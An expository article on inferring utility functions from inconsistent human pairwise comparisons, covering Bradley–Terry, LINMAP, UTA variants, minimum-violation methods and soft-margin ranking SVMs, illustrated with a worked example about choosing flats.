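# Learning preferences from inconsistent human comparisons: slack variables and noise-tolerant objectives

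## Learning what someone values from pairwise choices

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers what people value from their choices. It usually relies on pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two options and picks one, because this is often easier than putting a number on each. Economists, market researchers and the builders of recommendation systems have long collected such comparisons, and developers of language models now do too, by asking people which of two replies is better. A program then searches for a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with the higher number going to the option the person should choose. But people contradict themselves and sometimes pick the option they like less, so there may be no utility function that agrees with every answer, and a function that does may reproduce their mistakes.

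### From a choice to an inequality

If u(A) is the utility of option A, the answer "A rather than B" means that u(A) − u(B) > 0, and a questionnaire gives a list of such inequalities. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, 2024) illustrates the task with a woman called Alice, who compares room temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. The program has to predict whether she prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 19 questions, none of which involves 18 degrees, it cannot predict which she prefers. After 40, which still don't include that pair, it puts the probability that she prefers 20 close to 1. It can predict her answer to a question she wasn't asked only because it assumes something about the shape of u, in this case that similar temperatures have similar utilities.

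The simplest assumption is that utility is linear. Each option has a list of features x, each feature has a weight, and the option's utility is the weighted sum w·x. If the person chooses A over B, then w·d > 0, where d is the features of A minus the features of B. Each answer therefore gives one linear inequality on the unknown weights, and *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013) uses comparisons in this form to narrow down a set of candidate options. Each inequality rules out half of all possible weight vectors. Multiplying every weight by ten changes none of the inequalities, so the answers can reveal at most the direction of w.

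The margin of an answer, w·d, is the utility of the chosen option minus the utility of the rejected one. It is positive when the model ranks the two options as the person did and negative when it ranks them the other way round. A loss function turns each margin into a penalty, which is usually larger for smaller margins, and fitting a model means finding the weights with the smallest total loss. Many methods add a second penalty, called regularisation, for utility functions that are complicated or change abruptly. For a linear function, this penalty is often the sum of the squared weights.

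A model overfits when it matches the recorded answers, including the mistakes, so closely that it predicts new answers wrongly. The risk is greatest when there are few answers. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, point out that with so few answers, ranking methods that give every item its own score will produce rankings that a small change in the outcomes can overturn. To detect overfitting, researchers set some answers aside before fitting the model, then count how many of them it predicts correctly.

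Held-out answers also contain mistakes. The flip rate, ε, is the share of answers recorded the wrong way round. If ε is 10% among the held-out answers, a perfect utility function will agree with only 90% of them. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, therefore judge a learned function by its agreement with the true utility on unseen pairs, rather than with the noisy answers people would give. Researchers can use this standard in theory and in simulations, where they know the true utility, but not with real people.

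### The Bradley–Terry model

An inequality treats every answer as certain. The Bradley–Terry model replaces it with a probability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = u(A) − u(B).

If the two utilities are equal, the person chooses A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, or about 0.73, so the person chooses the worse option in about 27 cases out of 100. A difference of 3 raises the probability to about 0.95. The scale of the weights now matters, because multiplying them all by ten keeps the options in the same order but describes someone who hardly ever chooses the worse one.

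Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula in 1929 and applied it to the New York chess tournament of 1924, according to the historical notes in *Extreme Score Distributions in Countable-Outcome Round-Robin Tournaments of Equally Strong Players* (2026). Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The choice of a logistic curve is largely a convention. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley require only that the probability rise with the difference in scores, stay between 0 and 1, and sum to 1 across the two possible outcomes, and many other curves meet these conditions. Using the normal distribution instead gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model.

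The Bradley–Terry formula also has a psychological interpretation. In *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, Chen and Liu (2026) assume that a person has a fixed utility for each option, adds a random error to it when choosing, and picks the option with the larger sum. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has somewhat heavier tails, the Bradley–Terry formula follows.

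Fitting the model usually means choosing the utilities that make the recorded answers most probable. The loss for each answer is −ln P, which is 0.31 for a margin of 1 and 1.31 for a margin of −1. This is the standard starting point in language model training. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) opens its chapter on reward models, which score a language model's replies, with the Bradley–Terry version.

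### Reversals, cycles and answers that do not fit

Researchers use the word "inconsistent" for at least three different patterns in the answers.

A reversal occurs when a person chooses A over B on one occasion and B over A on another. No function u can satisfy both u(A) > u(B) and u(B) > u(A). Reversals are common enough that Bhatia and Loomes (2017), in *Noisy Preferences in Risky Choice*, treat it as a basic fact about choice that people may respond differently to an identical problem within a short time.

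A cycle of preferences needs at least three options. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) describes a survey participant who compared three ways of dividing a budget between three purposes. The participant chose (25, 50, 25) over (42, 32, 26), then (42, 32, 26) over (25, 32, 43), and then (25, 32, 43) over (25, 50, 25). Each choice is sensible on its own, but together they require three positive utility differences that add up to zero, which is impossible. The sum is zero because each option's utility is added once and subtracted once.

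Researchers have long disputed whether people have cyclic preferences or only produce cycles by accident. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of lotteries that ran from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. He concluded that a significant number of them preferred each lottery to the next but the last to the first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), he explained this by proposing that people look only at the prizes when the chances barely differ, and start to weigh the chances when the gap is wide. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsiders his data together with more than 20 other studies and finds that unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences is still lacking. No utility function can reproduce a cycle, whatever its cause, but the dispute affects what a fitted function means, because there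 is a true utility function to recover if the cycle is noise but not if it is genuine.

If a set of answers contains no reversal and no cycle, some ranking of the options respects every answer, and numbering the options in that order gives a utility function that fits. That function may not belong to the family the program is searching, however, which produces the remaining pattern, an answer that the chosen family cannot fit. For example, Alice's 19 answers include a preference for 20 degrees over 10 and another for 20 degrees over 25. A utility that is linear in temperature needs a positive slope to fit the first and a negative slope to fit the second. Under a linear model, her answers therefore look like they contain an error, although she has made no mistake and consistently prefers a middling temperature.

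### Why an answer may point the wrong way

Each of these patterns has several possible causes. The simplest is a slip, where the person prefers one option but reports the other. Chen and Liu mention limited attention, mood and imperfect perception of the question. A slip can be as likely on an easy question as on a hard one, and the Bradley–Terry model handles that badly. At a margin of 10, it gives the worse option a chance of about 1 in 22,000, but a tired person clicking through a survey may choose that option far more often.

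In a close call, the two options are nearly equal in value and the answer could go either way. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and measured the difficulty of a choice by how close the model's values for the two patients were. People changed their answers to repeated questions 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was harder.

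A wrong answer does little harm when two options are nearly equal in value, but we learn very little from a questionnaire full of such pairs. Ge and colleagues prove that under Bradley–Terry noise, or any noise whose distribution is continuous at zero, someone who chooses the pairs can make them so close in value that each answer is barely better than a coin toss. They show that the number of answers needed then grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

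The weights may also vary from one moment to the next, so even the majority of one person's repeated answers can mislead. Bhatia and Loomes consider a person who is, on average, slightly averse to risk and who chooses between $5 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. If the person's attitude to risk fluctuates evenly around that average and their responses also contain ordinary error, they take the gamble 53% of the time, although their average attitude favours the sure $5. Neither source of noise is itself biased towards the gamble, but utility is a curved function of the attitude to risk, so swings in one direction change utility more than equal swings in the other.

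A lasting change of mind is not an error. Someone who reflects on the kidney cases and then gives less weight to past drinking has answered correctly both before and after, according to their values at the time. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow such changes and ignore those caused by fatigue or wandering attention. They also concede that choices alone are a poor guide to how and why someone changed; both kinds of change appear in the record as reversals.

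Pooling answers from different people introduces disagreement between them. Suppose 70% of the answers to one question favour A over B. The Bradley–Terry model converts this to a utility difference of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. The figure would be the same for one hesitant person asked many times as for a hundred people with firm views, 30 of whom prefer B. If the data set doesn't identify who gave each answer, a researcher can't tell a minority opinion from a mistake. Chen and Liu note that the model's error term can stand for either randomness within one person or differences between people. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) separates the two by modelling the randomness within one person first and then adding the differences between people.

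### Four answers about flats

An invented example shows what a single mistake can do. Someone is choosing between flats that are scored in units of space and quiet. They care equally about the two, so their true weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 1). They compare four pairs of flats, and no flat appears twice. In answer A1, the chosen flat has one more unit of space than the rejected one and is equally quiet. In A2, it has one more unit of quiet and the same amount of space. In A3, it has three more units of space and one less of quiet. In A4, it has two fewer units of space and one more of quiet. A4 is a mistake, because the chosen flat is worse by 1 under the person's own weights.

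In a new decision, N, one flat has three more units of space than the other and two fewer of quiet. Under the true weights, the larger flat scores higher by 3 − 2 = 1.

| Answer | Difference vector (space, quiet) | Margin at the true weights (1, 1) | Margin at the weights (1, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| A2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2.5 |
| A3 | (3, −1) | 2 | 0.5 |
| A4, a mistake | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.5 |
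| N, the new decision | (3, −2) | 1 | −2 |

The four answers contain no reversal and no cycle, and a linear utility function fits them all. A1 and A2 require both weights to be positive. A3 requires 3w₁ − w₂ > 0, so w₂ < 3w₁. A4 requires −2w₁ + w₂ > 0, so w₂ > 2w₁. Any weights with w₂ between 2w₁ and 3w₁, such as (1, 2.5), satisfy all four.

All weights that match all four answers mispredict N. The margin of N is 3w₁ − 2w₂, and since w₂ exceeds 2w₁, this is less than 3w₁ − 4w₁ = −w₁, which is negative. The true weights predict N correctly, although they match only three of the four answers.

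The three correct answers alone don't settle N, because they allow any ratio w₂/w₁ between 0 and 3, and N comes out right only when the ratio is below 1.5. A correct fourth answer would have lowered the upper limit to 2, leaving mostly ratios that get N right. The mistaken answer instead leaves only ratios between 2 and 3, all of which get N wrong. A check for contradictions would miss the mistake, since these ratios fit all four answers.

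Replacing the inequalities with Bradley–Terry probabilities and choosing the weights that make the answers most probable doesn't help in this case either. The total loss over the four answers is 2.07 at the true weights, 1.34 at (1, 2.5) and 0.01 at (10, 25). It keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow. It can approach zero only if all four margins are positive, which again requires w₂ to be between 2w₁ and 3w₁. At (10, 25), the model assigns a probability of about two in a billion to the flat that the person would really prefer in N.

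## Linear programmes that measure how far answers are violated, from 1973

A linear utility function can fit all four answers about flats, so a program that requires full agreement will find one that fits the mistaken answer too. When answers contradict each other, the same program finds no function. In *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences*, Srinivasan and Shocker (1973) allowed the function to disagree with some answers, measured the size of each disagreement, and looked for the function with the smallest total. Their method, LINMAP, is a linear programme, meaning it minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard algorithms could already solve such problems quickly.

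### How LINMAP works

In its general form, LINMAP assumes that each person has an ideal point, a favourite combination of features, and prefers options that lie closer to it. Suppose option A has features a₁, a₂ and so on, the ideal point has coordinates o₁, o₂ and so on, and each feature p has a weight wₚ. The squared distance of A from the ideal is s(A) = Σ wₚ(aₚ − oₚ)², and the answer "A rather than B" requires s(B) − s(A) ≥ 0. The unknowns wₚ and oₚ are multiplied together here, which a linear programme cannot handle. But the terms in oₚ² cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

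s(B) − s(A) = Σ wₚ(bₚ² − aₚ²) − 2 Σ vₚ(bₚ − aₚ), where vₚ = wₚoₚ.

This is linear in w and v. The program solves for both and divides v by w to get the ideal point.

This is useful for preferences like Alice's about room temperature, which no linear utility could fit. Her preference for 20 degrees over 10 gives −300w + 20v ≥ 0, so her ideal temperature v/w is at least 15 degrees. Her preference for 20 over 25 gives 225w − 10v ≥ 0, so that temperature is at most 22.5 degrees.

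A companion paper, *Estimating the Weights for Multiple Attributes in a Composite Criterion Using Pairwise Judgments* (1973), treats the simpler case in which utility is a weighted sum of features, as it is for the flats. The margin of an answer is then w·d, and its violation is the amount by which the margin falls below zero. The sum of the violations, B, is what Srinivasan and Shocker call "poorness of fit". For linear utilities, the programme is:

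minimise z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ

subject to

- w·dᵢ + zᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i,
- w·d₁ + w·d₂ + … + w·dₙ = 1,
- all weights w and all zᵢ at least 0.

Each zᵢ is a slack variable, the amount by which the model may fall short of answer i. Since the programme minimises their sum, each zᵢ ends up equal to the violation of its answer. The equation in the middle fixes the scale. Without it, the programme could set every weight to zero, which would make every violation zero but rank nothing. If G is the sum of the positive margins, the equation amounts to G − B = 1, so agreement must exceed disagreement by one unit.

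Others had scored utility functions by their violations before LINMAP. In *The Positive Orthant Method*, de Leeuw (2018) traces the idea to his own reports of 1968 and to the psychologist Louis Guttman. His measure of fit is (G − B)/(G + B), which is 1 when the function agrees with every answer. His linear programme for maximising it has n! constraints for n options. LINMAP reaches the same optimum with far less computation. Its scaling rule makes G + B equal to 1 + 2B, so de Leeuw's measure becomes 1/(1 + 2B), and the weights that minimise B also maximise the measure.

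In simulations, Srinivasan and Shocker found that LINMAP recovered the true ideal point and weights on average, and that it performed satisfactorily even with about 20% of the judgements wrong. They also used the linear version to build a composite measure of managerial success. *A Consumer-Based Methodology for the Identification of New Product Ideas* applies LINMAP to each consumer separately, then searches for products that would lie close to many people's ideal points. A method that is right on average can still be far out for one person who has given only a few answers.

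### Five answers and many best functions

Suppose the researcher repeats question A2 and the person now picks the noisier flat. The new answer, A5, is a second mistake with the difference vector (0, −1), and no function can fit both A2 and A5.

The five difference vectors add up to (2, 0), so the scaling rule becomes 2w₁ = 1, which gives w₁ = 0.5 and leaves only w₂ to find.

| Answer | Margin at (0.5, w₂) | w₂ = 0 | w₂ = 0.5 | w₂ = 1 |
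|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A2 | w₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A3 | 1.5 − w₂ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A4, a mistake | w₂ − 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| A5, a mistake | −w₂ | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Total violation | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| N, the new decision | 1.5 − 2w₂ | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

As w₂ rises from 0 to 1, the violation of A4 falls by as much as the violation of A5 grows, so the total stays at 1. The total increases once w₂ passes 1, so every w₂ from 0 to 1 is optimal. These solutions get N right if w₂ is below 0.75 and wrong if it is above. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programmes, stops only at corners of the feasible region. It would return either (0.5, 0), which gives quiet no weight, or (0.5, 1), which gets N wrong. Later methods make the solution unique by requiring a margin of 1 from each answer and penalising large weights.

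Squaring the violations would also break this tie. Schilling's *Robustheit metrischer und nichtmetrischer Conjoint-Analyse* (1993) describes a method for consumer research in which Richard Johnson divided the squared violations by the sum of all squared margins. On the five answers, this measure has a single minimum at w₂ ≈ 0.38, which spreads the violation over A4 and A5 and gets N right. However, the problem is no longer a linear programme, so Johnson had to search for the minimum by steepest descent.

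Horsky and Rao (1984), in *Estimation of Attribute Weights from Preference Comparisons*, examine when linear-programming estimates are unique and unbiased. They describe the errors likely to arise when researchers collect the answers, and relate these errors to intransitivity. On this view, a person's answers may form a cycle because of measurement error, even if their values do not. To get more information, they recommend that people also compare pairs of pairs, saying whether they prefer A to B more strongly than C to D. Their programme, LINPAC, accepts both kinds of comparison and reduces to LINMAP when given only ordinary ones.

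For the flats, a researcher could ask whether the preference in A3 is stronger than the one in A2. Someone with the true weights would say yes, because the margin is 2 in A3 and 1 in A2. This answer gives 3w₁ − w₂ > w₂, or 3w₁ − 2w₂ > 0, which is the condition for predicting N correctly. But the question is harder than "which flat do you prefer?", and people can get it wrong too.

### UTA and the search among near-optimal functions

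Eric Jacquet-Lagrèze and Yannis Siskos published a different linear programme, UTA, in 1982. It starts from a person's ranking of some reference options, with ties allowed. A ranking cannot contain a reversal or a cycle, so any misfit comes from a conflict between the ranking and the family of utility functions the programme searches.

That family is wider than the weighted sums used for the flats. Siskos (2018) explains in *UTA Methods & Applications* that each criterion has its own utility function, made of straight pieces that may have different slopes but never fall as the criterion improves. An option's utility is the sum of these functions. The worst level of every criterion is worth 0 and the best levels together are worth 1, which serves the same purpose as LINMAP's scaling rule.

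UTA gives each option one error, an amount that the programme may add to the option's utility. In 1985 Siskos and Yannacopoulos gave each option two errors, one for overestimation and one for underestimation, and called the result UTASTAR. If an option's utility is too high for its place in the ranking, the programme can lower it directly instead of raising the others. For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, the corrected utility of the better option must exceed that of the worse one by a small amount δ, or equal it if they are tied. The programme minimises the sum of all errors. In the 1985 comparison, UTASTAR needed fewer steps than UTA, left smaller errors and reproduced the given rankings better. These are measures of computing effort and fit, and a closer fit need not mean better predictions.

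Even a perfect fit can leave the weights largely undetermined. Siskos gives the example of a traveller who ranks a suburban train first, two metro routes equal second, a bus third and a taxi last, judged on price, time and comfort. The programme finds a function with no error. But among the error-free functions, the one that gives price the greatest possible weight gives it 0.94 of the total, while the one that gives time the greatest possible weight gives price 0.05.

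After finding the smallest total error, UTASTAR considers every function whose error is at most slightly larger, finds the one that gives each criterion in turn its greatest weight, and averages these functions. The traveller's final weights are 0.51 for price, 0.34 for time and 0.15 for comfort, but they depend on this convention for choosing among functions that fit equally well. Beuthe and Scannella (2001) compared the main variants of UTA on two sets of data and found that some ways of choosing among multiple solutions predicted better than others. For the flats, averaging the two ends of the optimal range gives (0.5, 0.5), which has the true proportions only by luck, since the five answers give no reason to prefer the middle of the range.

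Siskos also lists a version of UTA that takes pairwise comparisons. Each answer has its own slack variable, which the researcher can weight by the person's confidence in the answer. If both features of the flats have scales of equal length, UTA's scaling rule makes w₁ + w₂ constant, say 1. The five answers then have a single optimum at (1/3, 2/3), with a total violation of 2/3, and N comes out wrong. The answers and the measure of violation are the same as in the LINMAP calculation, so the scaling rule, which seems only to rule out the all-zero solution, has changed which flat the program recommends. LINMAP's rule fixed w₁, but here raising w₂ also lowers w₁, so the violation of A4 shrinks three times as fast as that of A5 grows.

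### Deleting the fewest answers

A program can also count the answers it has to give up, whatever the size of each violation. Greco, Mousseau and Slowinski (2005), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, do this with an on/off variable vᵢ for each answer, which can only be 0 or 1. For a linear utility the constraint is

w·dᵢ + M·vᵢ ≥ ε,

where M is a very large number and ε a very small one. If vᵢ is 0, the function must agree with the answer. If vᵢ is 1, the constraint holds whatever the weights are, which amounts to deleting the answer. The programme minimises the sum of the vᵢ.

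On/off variables make the problem an integer programme, which generally takes longer to solve than a linear programme. Pedings, Langville and Yamamoto (2010), in *A Minimum Violations Ranking Method*, look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. They prove that, under certain conditions, a linear programme, which allows fractional values, gives the same optimum.

For the flats, the minimum number of deletions is one. With non-negative weights, no function can give A5 a positive margin, so the program must delete A5. That leaves the original four answers, including the mistaken A4, and every function that fits them gets N wrong. The tiny ε affects this result, because if a margin of exactly zero counted as agreement, the weights (1, 0) would satisfy both A2 and A5, and the program could delete A4 instead.

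Minimising total violation gives a different result from minimising the number of deleted answers because it takes account of the size of each violation. The function at (0.5, 1.25) contradicts only A5, but by 1.25. LINMAP selects (0.5, 0.5), which contradicts both A4 and A5 by 0.5 each, for a total of 1. The better choice depends on where the errors come from. When people make mistakes mostly on close calls, the true function will contradict their answers by small amounts, so a large violation is a reason to doubt the fitted function. But one mistake on an easy question can add more to the total than several on close calls and change the weights substantially, whereas counting deletions treats all errors equally.

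### Showing the conflict to the person

An analyst could run either programme without consulting the person who gave the answers. Greco and colleagues, however, search for other sets of answers whose removal would also work, and present these to the person as alternatives. *Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2003) deals with multiple-criteria decision aiding (MCDA), in which an analyst helps someone build a model of their own preferences. The person adds statements one at a time until the latest one makes the set impossible to satisfy. Withdrawing that statement is always a solution, but it may be the one the person is surest of, so Mousseau and colleagues compute the alternatives.

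One of their algorithms solves the on/off programme, records which statements it deleted, adds a constraint that rules out that set and any larger set containing it, and solves again. Another needs only linear programmes. In their example with two unknowns, the eighth constraint requires 0.6x₁ + x₂ to be at least 55, while the first seven allow at most 52.857. Constraints 2 and 3 set this limit, so at least one of them must go. Dropping only constraint 2 raises the limit to 54.348, and dropping only 3 raises it to 53.225, so neither is enough. Dropping 1 and 2 raises it to 70, and dropping 2 and 3 raises it to 57.18, so either pair is enough. The search also finds that dropping 3, 4, 5 and 6 works. The list includes larger sets because someone may prefer giving up two statements they care little about to giving up one that matters to them.

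They illustrate the dialogue with 39 firms that a bank has to sort into five classes by risk of failure. The data come from a real application, but the dialogue is invented. The decision maker places firm 31 in the second-riskiest class, and after that no set of weights fits all the statements. The algorithms find three statements, any one of which could be removed to solve the problem: the new placement, an earlier placement of firm 1 in the safest class, and a claim that one criterion matters at least as much as another. The decision maker keeps the two older statements and allows firm 31 to be in either the second-riskiest class or the next one.

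It helps to ask the person about a conflict because it can have causes that only they can tell apart. Greco and colleagues list three: the person's preferences may not fit the model, the person may have made an error, or the preferences may be unstable or depend on a criterion that the model leaves out. If someone turned down a flat because it smelled of damp, LINMAP would treat the answer as an error about space and quiet. A question might reveal the missing feature. Mousseau and colleagues add that people learn about their own preferences by facing such conflicts, and that it is very hard to find the cause without help. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) also identifies the comparisons that a model cannot reproduce together. Once the person has revised them, it describes the full range of weights that remain.

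This only works while the person is available and the list is short enough to discuss. A researcher with thousands of answers from an old survey can do little except tolerate the errors. Asking also misses mistakes that don't cause a conflict. With non-negative weights, the list for the flats has a single entry, A5. The person would rightly withdraw it, and the mistaken A4 would remain. If weights may be negative, the list also includes A2 with A4, and A1 with A2 and A3. The correct repair, withdrawing both A4 and A5, is not on the list in either case, because withdrawing A5 alone restores consistency.

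### Keeping every compatible function

Greco and colleagues also object to picking one function when many fit, so their method, UTA-GMS, keeps them all. To compare options x and y, it computes the smallest and largest values of U(x) − U(y) over every function compatible with the answers. If the smallest value is at least zero, x is at least as good as y under all of these functions, and the method reports this conclusion as sure. If only the largest value is at least zero, the method reports the conclusion as possible. The researcher doesn't have to decide how many straight pieces each criterion's function should have, because the method covers every function that never falls as a criterion improves. Before any answers come in, x is surely at least as good as y only if it is at least as good on every criterion. Further answers add to the sure conclusions and reduce the possible ones.

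For the traveller, this avoids presenting 0.51 as the weight of price when any value from 0.05 to 0.94 would fit the answers. But "sure" means only that the conclusion follows from the answers and the chosen family of functions. If we apply the same test to the flats with linear utilities, A1 to A4 give a prediction for N that is "sure" but wrong.

No function is compatible with all five answers, so the method has nothing to compare. Greco and colleagues let the person choose between removing the conflict and carrying on with it. To carry on, the analyst admits every function whose total error is below some limit. With LINMAP's scaling for the flats and a limit of 1, this admits every w₂ from 0 to 1. The margin of N then ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so either flat may be better. The program makes no recommendation, which fairly reflects the five answers.

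People can also say how confident they are in each answer. Greco and colleagues arrange the comparisons in nested sets by confidence and use the largest set that is consistent. If the person groups A4 and A5 together as doubtful, the method drops both and leaves N undecided. If they are more confident in A4 than in A5, it drops only A5 and gets N wrong.

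## Soft margins and the price of fitting every answer, from 1999

LINMAP's recommendation depended on its scaling rule, and five answers about flats left a range of weights tied. The support vector machine, which Cortes and Vapnik published in 1995 as a method for sorting data into two classes, needs no such rule and always returns a single set of weights. To use it on comparisons, a researcher puts the difference vectors (chosen minus rejected) in one class and their negatives in the other. The program then looks for a boundary through the origin that separates the two classes, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary gives the weights.

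### The soft-margin problem

The support vector machine demands a margin of 1 from every answer, where LINMAP demanded only 0, and it charges for large weights as well as for slack:

minimise ½|w|² + C(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

subject to

- w·dᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ for every answer i,
- ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i.

Here |w|² is the sum of the squared weights, ξᵢ is the slack variable of answer i, and C is the penalty per unit of slack. Setting every weight to zero no longer counts as a perfect fit, because every answer then has a slack of 1.

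The penalty on large weights has a geometric meaning. The distance from a difference vector dᵢ to the boundary is w·dᵢ/|w|. If every answer has a margin of at least 1, every vector is at least 1/|w| from the boundary, so the smallest weights that satisfy the answers leave the most room between the boundary and the nearest vector. The margin is called "hard" when no slack is allowed and "soft" when it is.

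The slack variables can be removed from the problem. For given weights, the cheapest slack that satisfies both constraints is 0 if the margin is at least 1, and 1 minus the margin otherwise. The problem is therefore the same as

minimise ½|w|² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − w·dᵢ).

The term max(0, 1 − margin) is the hinge loss. It is 0 for a margin of 1 or more, 1 for a margin of 0 and 2 for a margin of −1. LINMAP's penalties for the same three margins are 0, 0 and 1, so the hinge loss also penalizes answers that the model matches by a margin of less than 1.

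To see how much one answer can affect the weights, attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to each margin constraint and βᵢ ≥ 0 to each constraint ξᵢ ≥ 0, and write

L = ½|w|² + C Σ ξᵢ − Σ αᵢ(w·dᵢ − 1 + ξᵢ) − Σ βᵢξᵢ.

At the optimum, the derivatives of L with respect to w and ξᵢ are both zero, which gives w = Σ αᵢdᵢ and αᵢ + βᵢ = C. Neither multiplier can be negative, so αᵢ lies between 0 and C. The fitted w is therefore a weighted sum of the difference vectors, in which no answer's weight exceeds C.

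An answer with a margin above 1 has αᵢ = 0, so deleting it would not change the result. An answer with a margin below 1 has αᵢ = C, however far below it falls. Zacharia (2009), in *Regularized Algorithms for Ranking, and Manifold Learning for Related Tasks*, calls the answers that affect the result the "hard choices". The limit C protects the model from a mistaken answer. The hard margin has no such limit, so a single wrong answer can receive as much weight as it takes to fit it.

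### The flats at different prices

The four answers about flats, including the mistaken answer A4, show the effect of C. As before, a model gets the new decision, N, right if the margin on N is positive.

| C | Weights (space, quiet) | Slack of A1 | Slack of A2 | Slack of A3 | Slack of A4 | Margin of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 1 | (2/3, 1) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 4/3 | 0 |
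| 3.5 | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 17 or more | (2, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

At C = 0.1, no answer reaches a margin of 1, so each has the maximum coefficient of 0.1. The fitted weights are 0.1 times the sum of the four difference vectors, or 0.1 × (2, 1). The mistake has a slack of 1.3, which adds only 0.13 to the objective. Weights that fitted it better would reduce this penalty but increase the rest of the objective by more.

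At C = 17, the program fits every answer with a full margin. The weights are now 12 × A3 + 17 × A4 = 12 × (3, −1) + 17 × (−2, 1) = (2, 5). A1 and A2 have coefficients of zero, and A4, the mistaken answer, has the largest coefficient. Raising C further changes nothing, because there is no slack left to penalize.

Between these extremes, N is right for any C below about 0.73, tied from there to about 1.83, and wrong above that. At C = 0.4 the weights are (0.5, 0.5), exactly the true proportions, but nothing in the answers singles out that value of C. When C is very low, the weights follow the plain sum of the difference vectors, which depends heavily on which questions the researcher asked. Here the sum gives quiet half the weight of space, although the person cares equally about both.

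The soft margin also breaks LINMAP's tie. With the second mistake, A5, added to the data and C = 1, the only solution is (0.5, 0.5), which gets N right. N stays correct up to the same value of C as before, about 1.83, and is tied at any higher value, because A5 and A4 push the solution in opposite directions.

### Documents and search results

Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer applied the soft-margin method to preferences in their 1999 paper *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*. They wanted to place items in ordered ranks, such as "relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant" for documents. They turned every pair of items with different ranks into a comparison and solved the soft-margin problem on the difference vectors. They justified this with a theorem that limits how many new pairs a function can put in the wrong order. The limit tightens as the smallest margin grows, but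 it covers only functions that make no errors on the pairs used for fitting.

Their experiments were close to the hard margin too, since they set C to 1,000,000. The method ordered new items better than a support vector machine that treated the ranks as unrelated classes, both on simulated data and on 107 medical documents. These results support learning from comparisons but provide little evidence about tolerating mistakes, because such a large C nearly rules out slack. With that setting, the four answers about flats would give (2, 5).

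In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims needed more tolerance for noise because he inferred preferences from clicks. If someone reads a list of search results from the top and clicks on links 1, 3 and 7, they probably saw link 2 and skipped it. His program records that they prefer link 3 to link 2, and link 7 to links 2, 4, 5 and 6. It records no preference for link 1 because there was nothing above it to skip.

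Joachims wanted the weights that contradict the fewest of these preferences, but finding them is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. The sum of the slacks is a workable substitute. Every contradicted answer has a margin of zero or less and therefore needs a slack of at least 1, so the sum is never smaller than the number of contradicted answers. It can be much larger, as with the flats at C = 0.1, where the sum is 3.5 although the model contradicts only one answer.

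He collected clicks from 112 of his own searches and chose C from four values between 0.001 and 0.01. The resulting ranking SVM contradicted about 10% of the preferences in searches he had set aside, far fewer than Google or MSN Search did. The comparison put the search engines at a disadvantage, because every preference inferred from a click contradicts the order the links appeared in.

A test with about 20 users at a German university was fairer. Joachims trained the ranking SVM on 260 of their searches, then mixed the learned function's results with Google's in a single list, so that users couldn't tell which system had proposed a link. They clicked on more of the learned function's top links in 29 searches and on more of Google's in 13, with no difference in the remaining 46. The learned function's lead was statistically significant, but it had the advantage of using the rankings of Google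 and four other search engines as features.

### Choosing the price

A researcher with real answers can't look up the right value of C. If C is too low, the fit largely ignores the answers, and if it is too high, the fit reproduces their mistakes. A plot of prediction error on new answers against C is therefore typically U-shaped, as Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser explain in *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*. They also give a Bayesian reading of the trade-off, in which C, the weight on fit, should rise with the reliability of the answers and fall with the researcher's confidence that the model's weights are small.

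Researchers usually choose C by cross-validation, which needs no data beyond the original answers. In the leave-one-out form, for each candidate value of C, the program removes one answer, fits the weights to the rest and checks whether those weights predict the missing answer. It repeats this for every answer and counts the errors. The researcher keeps the C with the fewest errors and fits the final weights to all the answers.

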